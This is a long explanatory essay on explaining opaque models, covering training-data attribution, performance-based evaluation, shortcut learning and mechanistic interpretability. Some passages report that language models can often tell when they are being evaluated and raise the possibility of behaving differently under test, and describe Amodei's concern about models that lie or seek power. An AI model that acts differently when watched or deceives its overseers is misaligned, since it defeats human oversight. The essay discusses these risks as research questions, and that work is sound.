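Commercial products now commonly fetch documents and give them to a language model before it answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) mentions Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity as examples. The links under such answers lead to documents the model was given, usually web pages, and not to its training data. Steerling-8B, a more recent language model, has built-in tracing to training data, but most developers who want such tracing have to add it after training.

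### Removing one example and retraining

Since at least 2017, researchers have been trying to explain a trained network's predictions by referring to its training data, though Capps told the Senate that nobody can do this.

The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain, and see how much the prediction changes. Researchers call this *leave-one-out* retraining and often use it as the standard for judging faster methods. Suppose Ana's bank has 50,000 past loans and can train its network in ten minutes. Retraining once for each loan, to measure how much each contributed to her 31%, would take 347 days. The method is impractical for OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that learned from 3.2 billion documents.

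Training also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data might give Ana 31% and 29%. The effect of one loan could easily be smaller than that difference, so the bank would have to average several runs for each loan.

*Influence functions*, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining:

> influence of example i on the prediction = −∇f(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ)

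Here z is the case to explain, say Ana's application, and zᵢ is the i-th training example. The output for Ana is f(z), and L(zᵢ) is the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce, on example i. The symbol ∇ stands for a *gradient*, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast a quantity changes as that weight increases. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of how fast the gradient of the average training loss itself changes, so it describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. H⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up after H⁻¹ has been applied. The formula estimates how the output would change if example i counted slightly more in training. (Some papers leave out the minus sign and reverse the meaning of the scores.)

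A model with a single parameter θ, which it predicts as every borrower's risk of default, shows how this works. Its training data are ten loans, of which two defaulted (outcome 1) and eight were repaid (outcome 0), and the loss on each is ½(θ − outcome)². Training sets θ to the average outcome, 0.2. The output is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. For a defaulted loan, the gradient of the loss is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and H is 1, so the influence is −1 × 1 × (−0.8) = 0.8. Removing that loan lowers its weight in the average loss from 1/10 to zero, so the formula gives a fall in θ of 0.8 × 1/10 = 0.08, to 0.12. Retraining on the other nine loans gives 1/9, or about 0.111. The estimate is slightly wrong because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and a change of 1/10 is too large.

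### Why the estimates fail in large networks

For the bank's network, H would be a table with a million rows and a million columns, which is too large to invert. Researchers approximate it, and some leave it out.

A better approximation of H wouldn't fix every problem, because the formula also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training ends at its single lowest point. Removing an example then shifts that point a little. The one-weight model's loss has this shape, but a large network's loss has many low points, and retraining without one example may lead to a different one. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) note in *TRAK* that influence functions work well for linear and other simple models but can perform poorly in deep networks.

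The training examples that an attribution method ranks highest often look convincing whether or not they mattered, so inspecting them is a poor test of the method. Park and colleagues instead test whether the method can predict what happens when networks are retrained on part of the data. They train five networks on each of 100 random halves of the training data and average the five outputs for a given test case. The method predicts each average by adding up its scores for the examples in that half. The *rank correlation* between the predicted and actual averages is 1 if the method puts the 100 halves in exactly the right order and around 0 if its predictions are no better than chance. Park and colleagues average this correlation over 2,000 test cases and call the result the *linear datamodeling score*.

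The most accurate known method at the time was to train thousands of networks on random subsets and fit a score for each example to the results. Their own method, TRAK, gets comparable grades with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computing. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Replace the network by a linear approximation that is accurate near its trained weights, so that each training example is represented by its gradient.
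2. Compress these gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve how similar any two of them are.
3. Apply a well-tested formula for the influence of examples on simple linear classifiers.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on different random subsets.
5. Set small scores to zero, since most examples barely affect any one prediction.

In one test, a network judged whether a sentence answered a question about the band Lindisfarne's genre of music. TRAK rated a question about the music genre at a nightclub called Junk as the most helpful training example, and one about the genre in which Madonna started out as the most harmful.

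TRAK did better than influence functions on image classifiers and on a BERT network that judged question-and-answer pairs. These networks are small enough to train 500 times to test the attribution scores. Nobody can afford to do that for a leading language model, so its attribution scores would be estimates that no one has checked against retraining.

### Matching text in 4.6 trillion tokens

OLMoTrace finds passages in an OLMo 2 answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, which contains 4.6 trillion tokens. It does not estimate how much the data influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest matching passages, keeps those made up of the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents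 by the keywords they share with the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the documents for relevance on 98 conversations. They used GPT-4o as a judge after its ratings had mostly agreed with a human expert's. It gave the first document an average of 1.82 out of 3 and the first five an average of 1.50, so the documents were usually on a related topic. This doesn't show that they influenced the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes. They think influence functions require too much computation for data on this scale, and they use matching text as a hint of where the model may have learned something.

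Later tests show that this hint can miss a lot. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same matching method on OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. Of the matched text, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. Some imbalance was inevitable because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning, but someone who wants to know why the model condemned an action still gets almost no information about the verdict itself. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because every changed name interrupts a match.

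### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Wording can also distort the results of influence functions. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, cite a 2022 experiment in which plain keyword search rivalled or beat influence methods at finding the training text behind a fact. They suspect that one cause is the practice of measuring influence on a single answer, since the examples that affect its exact words may have little to do with what the user cares about.

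Concept Influence instead estimates which training examples push a language model towards a trait, such as flattery or "evil". It uses directions that other researchers had found inside language models. When a trait is present, the network's internal numbers shift along the corresponding direction. Concept Influence replaces ∇f in the formula with the gradient of this shift.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence, a method for ranking training examples by influence, on a language model with about 7 billion weights. They gave the model extra training on data that was half harmless and half harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then ranked the examples, removed some, retrained the model, and had another language model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all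 four datasets. With insecure code, training on all the data gave a score of about 1. Training on only the most influential examples gave about 10, according to FAR.AI's summary of the paper. This is good evidence because the model was actually retrained, but it concerns groups of examples and a general trait, so it would be of limited help to someone asking about one answer.

The method and influence functions each took about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, but a shortcut called Vector Filter took 57 seconds. It measures only how strongly each example activates the evil direction and ignores training effects. On a real collection of human conversations, training on all of the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest also gave 67 for instructions but only 0.8 for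 evil, the best result of any method. The shortcut failed when the harmful examples looked very different from the behaviour they caused, and it sometimes missed them entirely in a dataset of wrong answers to school maths problems.

### What a source is good for

A network that is given a source may not use it. RETRO answered 45.5% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar network that could not look up passages. But a rival system built on a different network reached 51.4%, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO relied too little on the passages it retrieved. They suggested that researchers look for ways to force it to use them.

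Developers can test whether a passage in the model's input affected its answer more easily than they can test the influence of training data. They can remove the passage, run the model again, and see whether the answer changes. This is leave-one-out testing without the retraining. If the answer changes, the passage mattered, but an unchanged answer doesn't show that it was irrelevant, because the network may have learned the same fact in training. The test also doesn't show how the network used the passage, since it could have copied a number from it correctly or misread it.

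A traced source is useful even to someone who doesn't know how the network used it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo 2 generates the statement that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, and the user can open the document, see which website it came from and decide whether to trust it. The user can do this whether or not the model learned the fact from that document. The user still has to read it, because the matching words could come from an unreliable site or from a page that quotes the claim to refute it.

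Tracing a prediction to its training data works well for facts that a document can settle, but no document can settle whether Ana will repay. She or the bank could check Boris's record for a clerk's mistake, but if the record is correct, they have learned only about Boris.

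## The case for judging a model by its performance

The points table shows Ana which two facts led to her rejection, and the nearest-neighbour model shows her Boris's case. The bank can't learn from either explanation which of its models makes the fewest mistakes. Some people think the bank should test all three models, use whichever performs best even if it isn't readable, and rely on tests and monitoring instead of understanding how the model works.

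### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, divided statisticians into two groups. The first assumes a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, then estimates the weights and draws conclusions from them. The second treats nature's process as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts well on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first group and 2%, including himself, to the second.

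He complained that the first group's conclusions are about the formula, not nature. If the formula imitates nature badly, the conclusions may be wrong, however easy they are to read. Very different formulas can also fit the data equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may have almost the same error while implying that different variables matter.

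One of his examples uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, was wrong for 17.4% when it used all 19 variables. Its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone was wrong for 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives.

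A random forest misclassified only 12.3% of the patients. To find out which variables it relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error grew. It grew most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest that used either one alone misclassified 14.3%. He concluded that the opaque model had given him more reliable information about the disease than the readable one.

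The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is only about eight patients. Breiman also reports that logistic regression on variable 12 alone misclassified 15.7% of patients, so he had used the forest to find a one-variable model that beat the 19-variable one. This fits his advice to seek accuracy first and then try to understand the reasons for it, but it also suggests that a good readable model existed.

Breiman thought that the most accurate models are generally complex. Rudin (2025) disputes this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, partly because today's computers can find simple models that computers in Breiman's time could not.

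Breiman would accept accuracy on held-out data in place of understanding. The statistician David Cox, in a comment published with the essay, agreed that this is sometimes enough, for instance in short-term economic forecasting. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, such as what would happen to US cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Held-out data come from the old conditions, so a good score on them doesn't show that a model would predict well under new ones.

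### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they had evidence that patients got better on both drugs.

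London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London also thinks doctors are poor judges of when to overrule a statistical method. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction.

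He therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that its benefits make up for the extra errors. But he would still require developers to test a system on data from several settings and then run a trial that compares it with standard care and measures what happens to patients. He also wants regulators to approve it only for the tasks it was tested on, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and hospitals to keep auditing it.

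The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a network's input depends on the local scanner and on how staff fill in records, so a trial in one hospital may predict results in another less reliably for a network than for a drug.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London that patients benefit only if doctors use a system's output well, and that doctors may do better with a less accurate system they can interpret. London's trials could settle this case by case, because they measure patients' health and not just the system's accuracy. Trials are less useful for answering the objection in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that opacity deprives patients of answers about their own treatment, because a patient might want those answers even if the treatment works.

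### Interpretability as a means to something else

*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a 2020 paper by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to some further end, such as finding out whether a decision is justified or whether a system discriminates. She thinks they should pursue those ends directly, because treating interpretability as the goal rules out other ways of reaching them.

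For example, an auditor who wants to know whether Ana's bank treats women fairly could compare the network's error rates for women and men. If the network refuses 15% of the women who would have repaid but only 8% of the men, the auditor has found a problem without examining the network's weights.

The auditor would have trouble getting these numbers, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses. The points table's test results have the same gap, but the auditor can read the table itself.

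Krishnan's argument is also weaker where people are owed the explanation itself. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. The Austrian mobile-phone case showed that European law gives a refused customer a right to an explanation, which a table of error rates would not satisfy.

### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop modern neural networks, asked people on Twitter to suppose they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

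He had already answered a more general version of this question in a 2018 interview, which *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes. Asked about AI's role in decisions, he said it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations. He thinks people can't explain most of what they do either. He wanted regulators to look at performance and use experiments to find out whether a system is biased and whether it would kill fewer people than a human would.

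The surgeon is still hypothetical. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University had a robot carry out a long stage of gallbladder removal on its own, but it was slower than a human surgeon and unlikely to reach patients soon, according to Hackaday's *Do You Trust This AI for Your Surgery* (2025). The robot succeeded on all eight organs it was tested on, which came from dead pigs, but eight is too few to show how often it would fail.

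Suppose, though, that a large trial has established the 90%. The patient still has to ask whether it applies to her. Her hospital may have different equipment, or she may be older than the patients in the trial. Say that the AI's cure rate falls to 50% if conditions differ in some way that matters, that the human's stays at 80%, and that the chance of such a difference is p:

> AI's expected cure rate = 0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.9 − 0.4p

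This is above 0.8 as long as p is below 25%. So the patient should still choose the AI if she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the trial doesn't apply to her, but not if she thinks the chance is one in three. If the AI's rate fell only to 70%, the AI would be the better choice as long as p was below 50%. If the rate fell to zero, p would have to be below about 11%.

Hinton's question leaves out p, and most of the disagreement is about how large p is and how to reduce it. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes the models generalise less well and leads doctors to make worse decisions with them.

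An average can also hide a group for whom the AI is worse. If four-fifths of patients have a common type of tumour, an AI that cures 95% of them and 70% of the rest cures 90% overall, but patients with the rarer type should choose the human. A trial that reports results by group would show this if the researchers chose the right groups.

Monitoring can limit the damage if the trial's results don't apply in practice. A hospital could stop using the AI surgeon if six of its first 20 operations fail. If the true cure rate is 90%, there is about a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake, and if the rate has fallen to 50%, there is a 98% chance of detecting the drop. This works well for failures that appear within days. With cancer, it may take years to find out whether a patient is cured, and by then the AI could have operated on hundreds more.

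Insurance is another possible safeguard. An insurer can set a premium from a record of past failures without knowing what caused them, and a hospital that pays the premium has a reason to avoid unreliable systems. But a new system has no such record, and it may be unclear who should pay when it fails. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2025) is a white paper on liability for surgical AI.

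Hinton himself has read too much into performance on a narrow task. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he later admitted he had moved too quickly and focused too narrowly on image analysis.

### Predictions that someone can check

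A patient has to trust a surgeon's average results because she can't check her own operation in advance. But people can check the answers of some opaque models individually.

AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, though nobody can easily examine what it has learned about proteins. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the model does in minutes what used to take months or years in a laboratory, and DeepMind has released more than 200 million predicted structures.

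Biologists trust AlphaFold largely because of its results in a contest called CASP. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant.

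A laboratory can also test any single prediction, for instance with X-rays. Nobody will do this for all 200 million, but a company that wants to design a drug around one protein can check that prediction before it spends much money. If AlphaFold2 fails on an unusual protein, the company loses only what it spent on the test.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* applies the same idea to doctors. It accepts a black box that suggests a diagnosis if the doctor can then confirm it independently, as a writer can confirm a spelling checker's suggestion by looking at it. Blackman, in a 2025 review of the arguments, likewise finds a strong case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This reasoning allows a system that points to a possible tumour on a scan. It doesn't cover a 31% risk of default, because nobody can confirm that figure by rereading Ana's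 file.

### When a model learns the wrong thing

A model can score well on a test by using a clue that will be missing or mean something different when the model is used later. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Zech and colleagues documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did.

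Performance here is the chance that the network rates a random image with pneumonia as riskier than a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

The two sources differed so much that a model could do well without using any information about the lungs. Rating every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image would score 0.861 on the combined data. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, but this ability was of no use on images from Indiana.

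Supporters of testing can point out that testing the network on X-rays from Indiana exposed the failure without anyone having to understand the network. A hospital that tests a network on its own patients before using it would catch many such failures. This is a good reply, and it supports London's demand for tests in several settings over Breiman's reliance on held-out data, which usually come from the same source as the training data.

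But some shortcuts work at every site. Caruana and colleagues (2015) discuss models that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was correct, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. If other hospitals do the same, such a model will pass its test there too. It becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide which patients to send home.

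London answers that the model accurately predicts the risk of death under normal care, and that the hospital would be using it for a different task, on which nobody had tested it. London is right, but in a trial of the new use, the hospital would discover the problem by sending asthmatic patients home. Someone who could read the model might notice the strange effect it gives asthma before the trial began.

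### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model may be able to detect from its input that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked leading models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best models did much better than chance but worse than people.

This doesn't show that the models behave differently during tests. But if one did, adding more test sites would not help, because the model might recognise each one as a test. Developers can make tests more realistic, or check a random sample of the model's real work. Sampling avoids this problem as long as nothing in the input marks the sampled cases, but it finds failures only after the model is in use.

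## The case for studying a black box from the inside

If a language model may behave differently when it detects a test, its developers could look at what it computes as well as what it does. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, made this case in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He takes it as given that the most capable AI will consist of large neural networks and that nobody can stop their progress. He therefore wants researchers to learn how to understand such networks after training, before the networks become overwhelmingly powerful. (A few developers instead train networks to be interpretable from the start.)

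Amodei worries most about deception. He compares looking for it in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is unreliable. He wants a "brain scan" that finds tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weak points in a model's safeguards. He also mentions mortgage lending, where the law can require explanations that nobody can give for a neural network. With a good enough scan, Ana's bank could keep its network and still tell her what produced the 31%.

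Amodei bet that such scans would be possible within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some using interpretability tools. He didn't say whether those teams would have failed without the tools, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

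### Reading one neuron at a time

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and collect the ones that activate it most. If those inputs all show cars, the neuron is probably a car detector. Researchers can then look at the weights that lead into it. Amodei writes that in one image network, the car detector received input from wheel detectors and responded when the wheels were below the rest of the car. Researchers call a group of connected parts like this a *circuit*.

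In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed in *Zoom In* that people could understand a whole network neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. But they also found a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from Google, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives what became the usual interpretation, that the neuron wasn't, as far as anyone could tell, responding to something cats and cars have in common.

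A neuron that seems to respond to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. Amodei recalls that when he and Olah began to study language models at Anthropic, they found that some neurons had a clear meaning but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

### Superposition, with two neurons and five concepts

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Scott Alexander's blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two neurons could hold five concepts. Here is a version with exact numbers, in which neurons can be negative as well as positive:

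| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| piano | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The next layer checks for a concept by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adding the results. Suppose a text is only about a dog, so that A is 1 and B is 0. The sum is 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and rain, and −0.81 for heart and piano. If the next layer discards everything below 0.5, only dog remains.

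If a text is about a dog and a heart, the rows add up to 0.19 for A and 0.59 for B. The check then gives 0.19 for dog, 0.19 for heart and 0.62 for apple, so the next layer receives apple, which isn't in the text, and misses dog and heart. This matters little if the concepts are rare. If dog and heart each appear independently in one text in a thousand, they appear together in one in a million. Larger layers can also represent many more concepts, because thousands of neurons allow an enormous number of combinations that barely interfere with one another.

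Someone who studied only neuron A would find that it responds to dogs, apples and rain. Superposition therefore makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For instance, a network could store dog as (0.71, 0.71) and apple as (0.71, −0.71). Neuron A would respond equally to both, but the two neurons would represent only two concepts, and the next layer could tell the concepts apart perfectly.

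### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the rows of the table without knowing them in advance. The main tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes in the list x of activations in one layer, turns it into a longer list f of features, and tries to rebuild x from f:

> f = max(0, W·x + b)
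>
> x̂ = V·f + c
>
> loss = (squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Training adjusts W, V, b and c on activations from a large number of texts. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises active features, so most entries of f are zero for any given text. Each column of V is the combination of neurons for one feature, like a row of the table. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most, which they read themselves or give to a language model to read.

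Given the activations (1, 0), a well-trained autoencoder would report only dog. Given (0.19, 0.59), it would mistakenly report apple, as the next layer does. Dog and heart at strength 1 each reproduce these activations exactly, and so does apple at strength 0.62. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for dog and heart and 0.062 for apple, so the autoencoder selects apple. Researchers assume that the explanation with the fewest and weakest features is usually the right one, but in this case the right one is dog and heart.

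Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for music genres that express discontent. It could also strengthen features, and used this to make a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the features Anthropic found are at most about 3% of the total.

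### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Anthropic's researchers addressed this in 2025 with *circuit tracing*, which works roughly like this:

1. Train a stand-in for the network in which sparse features replace the neurons.
2. Give it a prompt and note which features are active.
3. For each pair of connected features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the strength of the connection, to get its contribution to the later one.
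4. Drop the small contributions, group features with similar meanings, and draw what is left as a diagram.
5. Change a feature in the original network and check whether the output changes as the diagram implies.

One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed two steps rather than a single learned association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". The Dallas features activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

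The replacement in step 5 is the strongest part of the evidence because it tests the original network directly. The diagram describes the stand-in, so it is open to Rudin's objection that an explanation may match a black box's outputs and still be wrong about how it works. However, Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and each diagram covers a single prompt.

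### A simpler method did better

Around the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task. The team tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. They compared the autoencoder's features with a *linear probe*, which Scott Alexander, in his later post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, calls the dumbest possible technique.

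In Alexander's example, a researcher records three neurons while the model processes texts about cats, and their average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To check whether a new text is about cats, the researcher can multiply each neuron's activation by its average and add up the results. Activations of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.62, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0 give 0.08, so the first text is more likely to be about cats. In practice, researchers usually fit the numbers to labelled examples, just as the bank would fit a linear model to past loans.

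DeepMind's probes were nearly perfect at detecting harmful requests, even unfamiliar kinds. No single sparse autoencoder feature detected them well. A combination of about twenty features could fit the training examples but did worse than the probe on new kinds of request, where features that captured the concept of "harmful" should have helped most. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders as a result.

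Alexander describes other disappointments. Different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers had named "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the resulting features scored about as well on common automatic measures as features from trained networks. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same problem with saliency maps.

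Probes don't completely replace sparse autoencoders, because a researcher has to know what to look for and collect examples of it before training a probe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal a kind of bad behaviour that nobody has thought of. But Amodei's scan is supposed to find lying and power-seeking, which researchers already know to look for. For these, a sparse autoencoder would have to work better than probes, which take fewer resources.

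### Too big to explain

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour people usually can't work out from the smallest parts, and that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They point to a long series of methods, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, that attracted excitement and then disappointed. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

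A terabyte is about as much text as a million books, and reading one a day would take more than 2,700 years. No one could understand a model that size the way Ana understands the points table. Biologists don't understand a human cell that way either, but they know enough about some of its parts to design drugs. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know whether a model is lying about a particular file needs to understand only the parts involved, if those parts can be separated from the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strongest if the parts can't be separated, and so far researchers have separated only a few.

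Nanda has also lowered his aims. He once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but by late 2025 he thought this was unlikely to work in time. His team now starts from a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and checks the result on a task with a known answer. He treats interpretability as one safeguard among several and doesn't expect it to prove that a model is safe.

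### The cat-and-car neuron again

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works for the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had given up on single neurons too early. He says that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition.

Cammarata went back to the neuron for cats and cars and thought for a few seconds about what one thing it might detect. He decided it was a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the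 neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

The pool table is good evidence, since nobody would expect a cat-and-car detector to respond to it. But with enough effort, people can find something in common among almost any list of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that all are made in Italy. To test this idea, a researcher would have to show the neuron other Italian products and similar products from elsewhere, and see whether it responds to them differently.

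Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than more mixtures of unrelated concepts. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller versions should have contained more of those mixtures.

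This does test superposition, though it depends on his judgement of which neurons are interpretable. Results on the original network are less favourable to him. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found features in the network's early layers that weren't apparent from single neurons, including detectors for curves at missing angles. So even where most neurons make sense, they may not show everything the network represents.

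### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata helped test all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. A language model wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers checked whether the description predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the descriptions did. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

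For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that is positive for one topic and negative for another counts as two poles with one job each.

With a sample of 500, chance could shift the 70% figure by only about four percentage points either way. The researchers' definition of "one main job" matters much more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The models differ, and a neuron can have one main job even if no short description predicts its activations well.

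Cammarata himself warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to voyages in general and the steam engines of the time, which someone could count as one job or several. Cammarata thinks such neurons grow like branches during training, and calls this *recursive generalization*. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it an arbitrary mixture.

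Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since a researcher may know what most neurons respond to but very little about what the network does with them.

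### The technical paper

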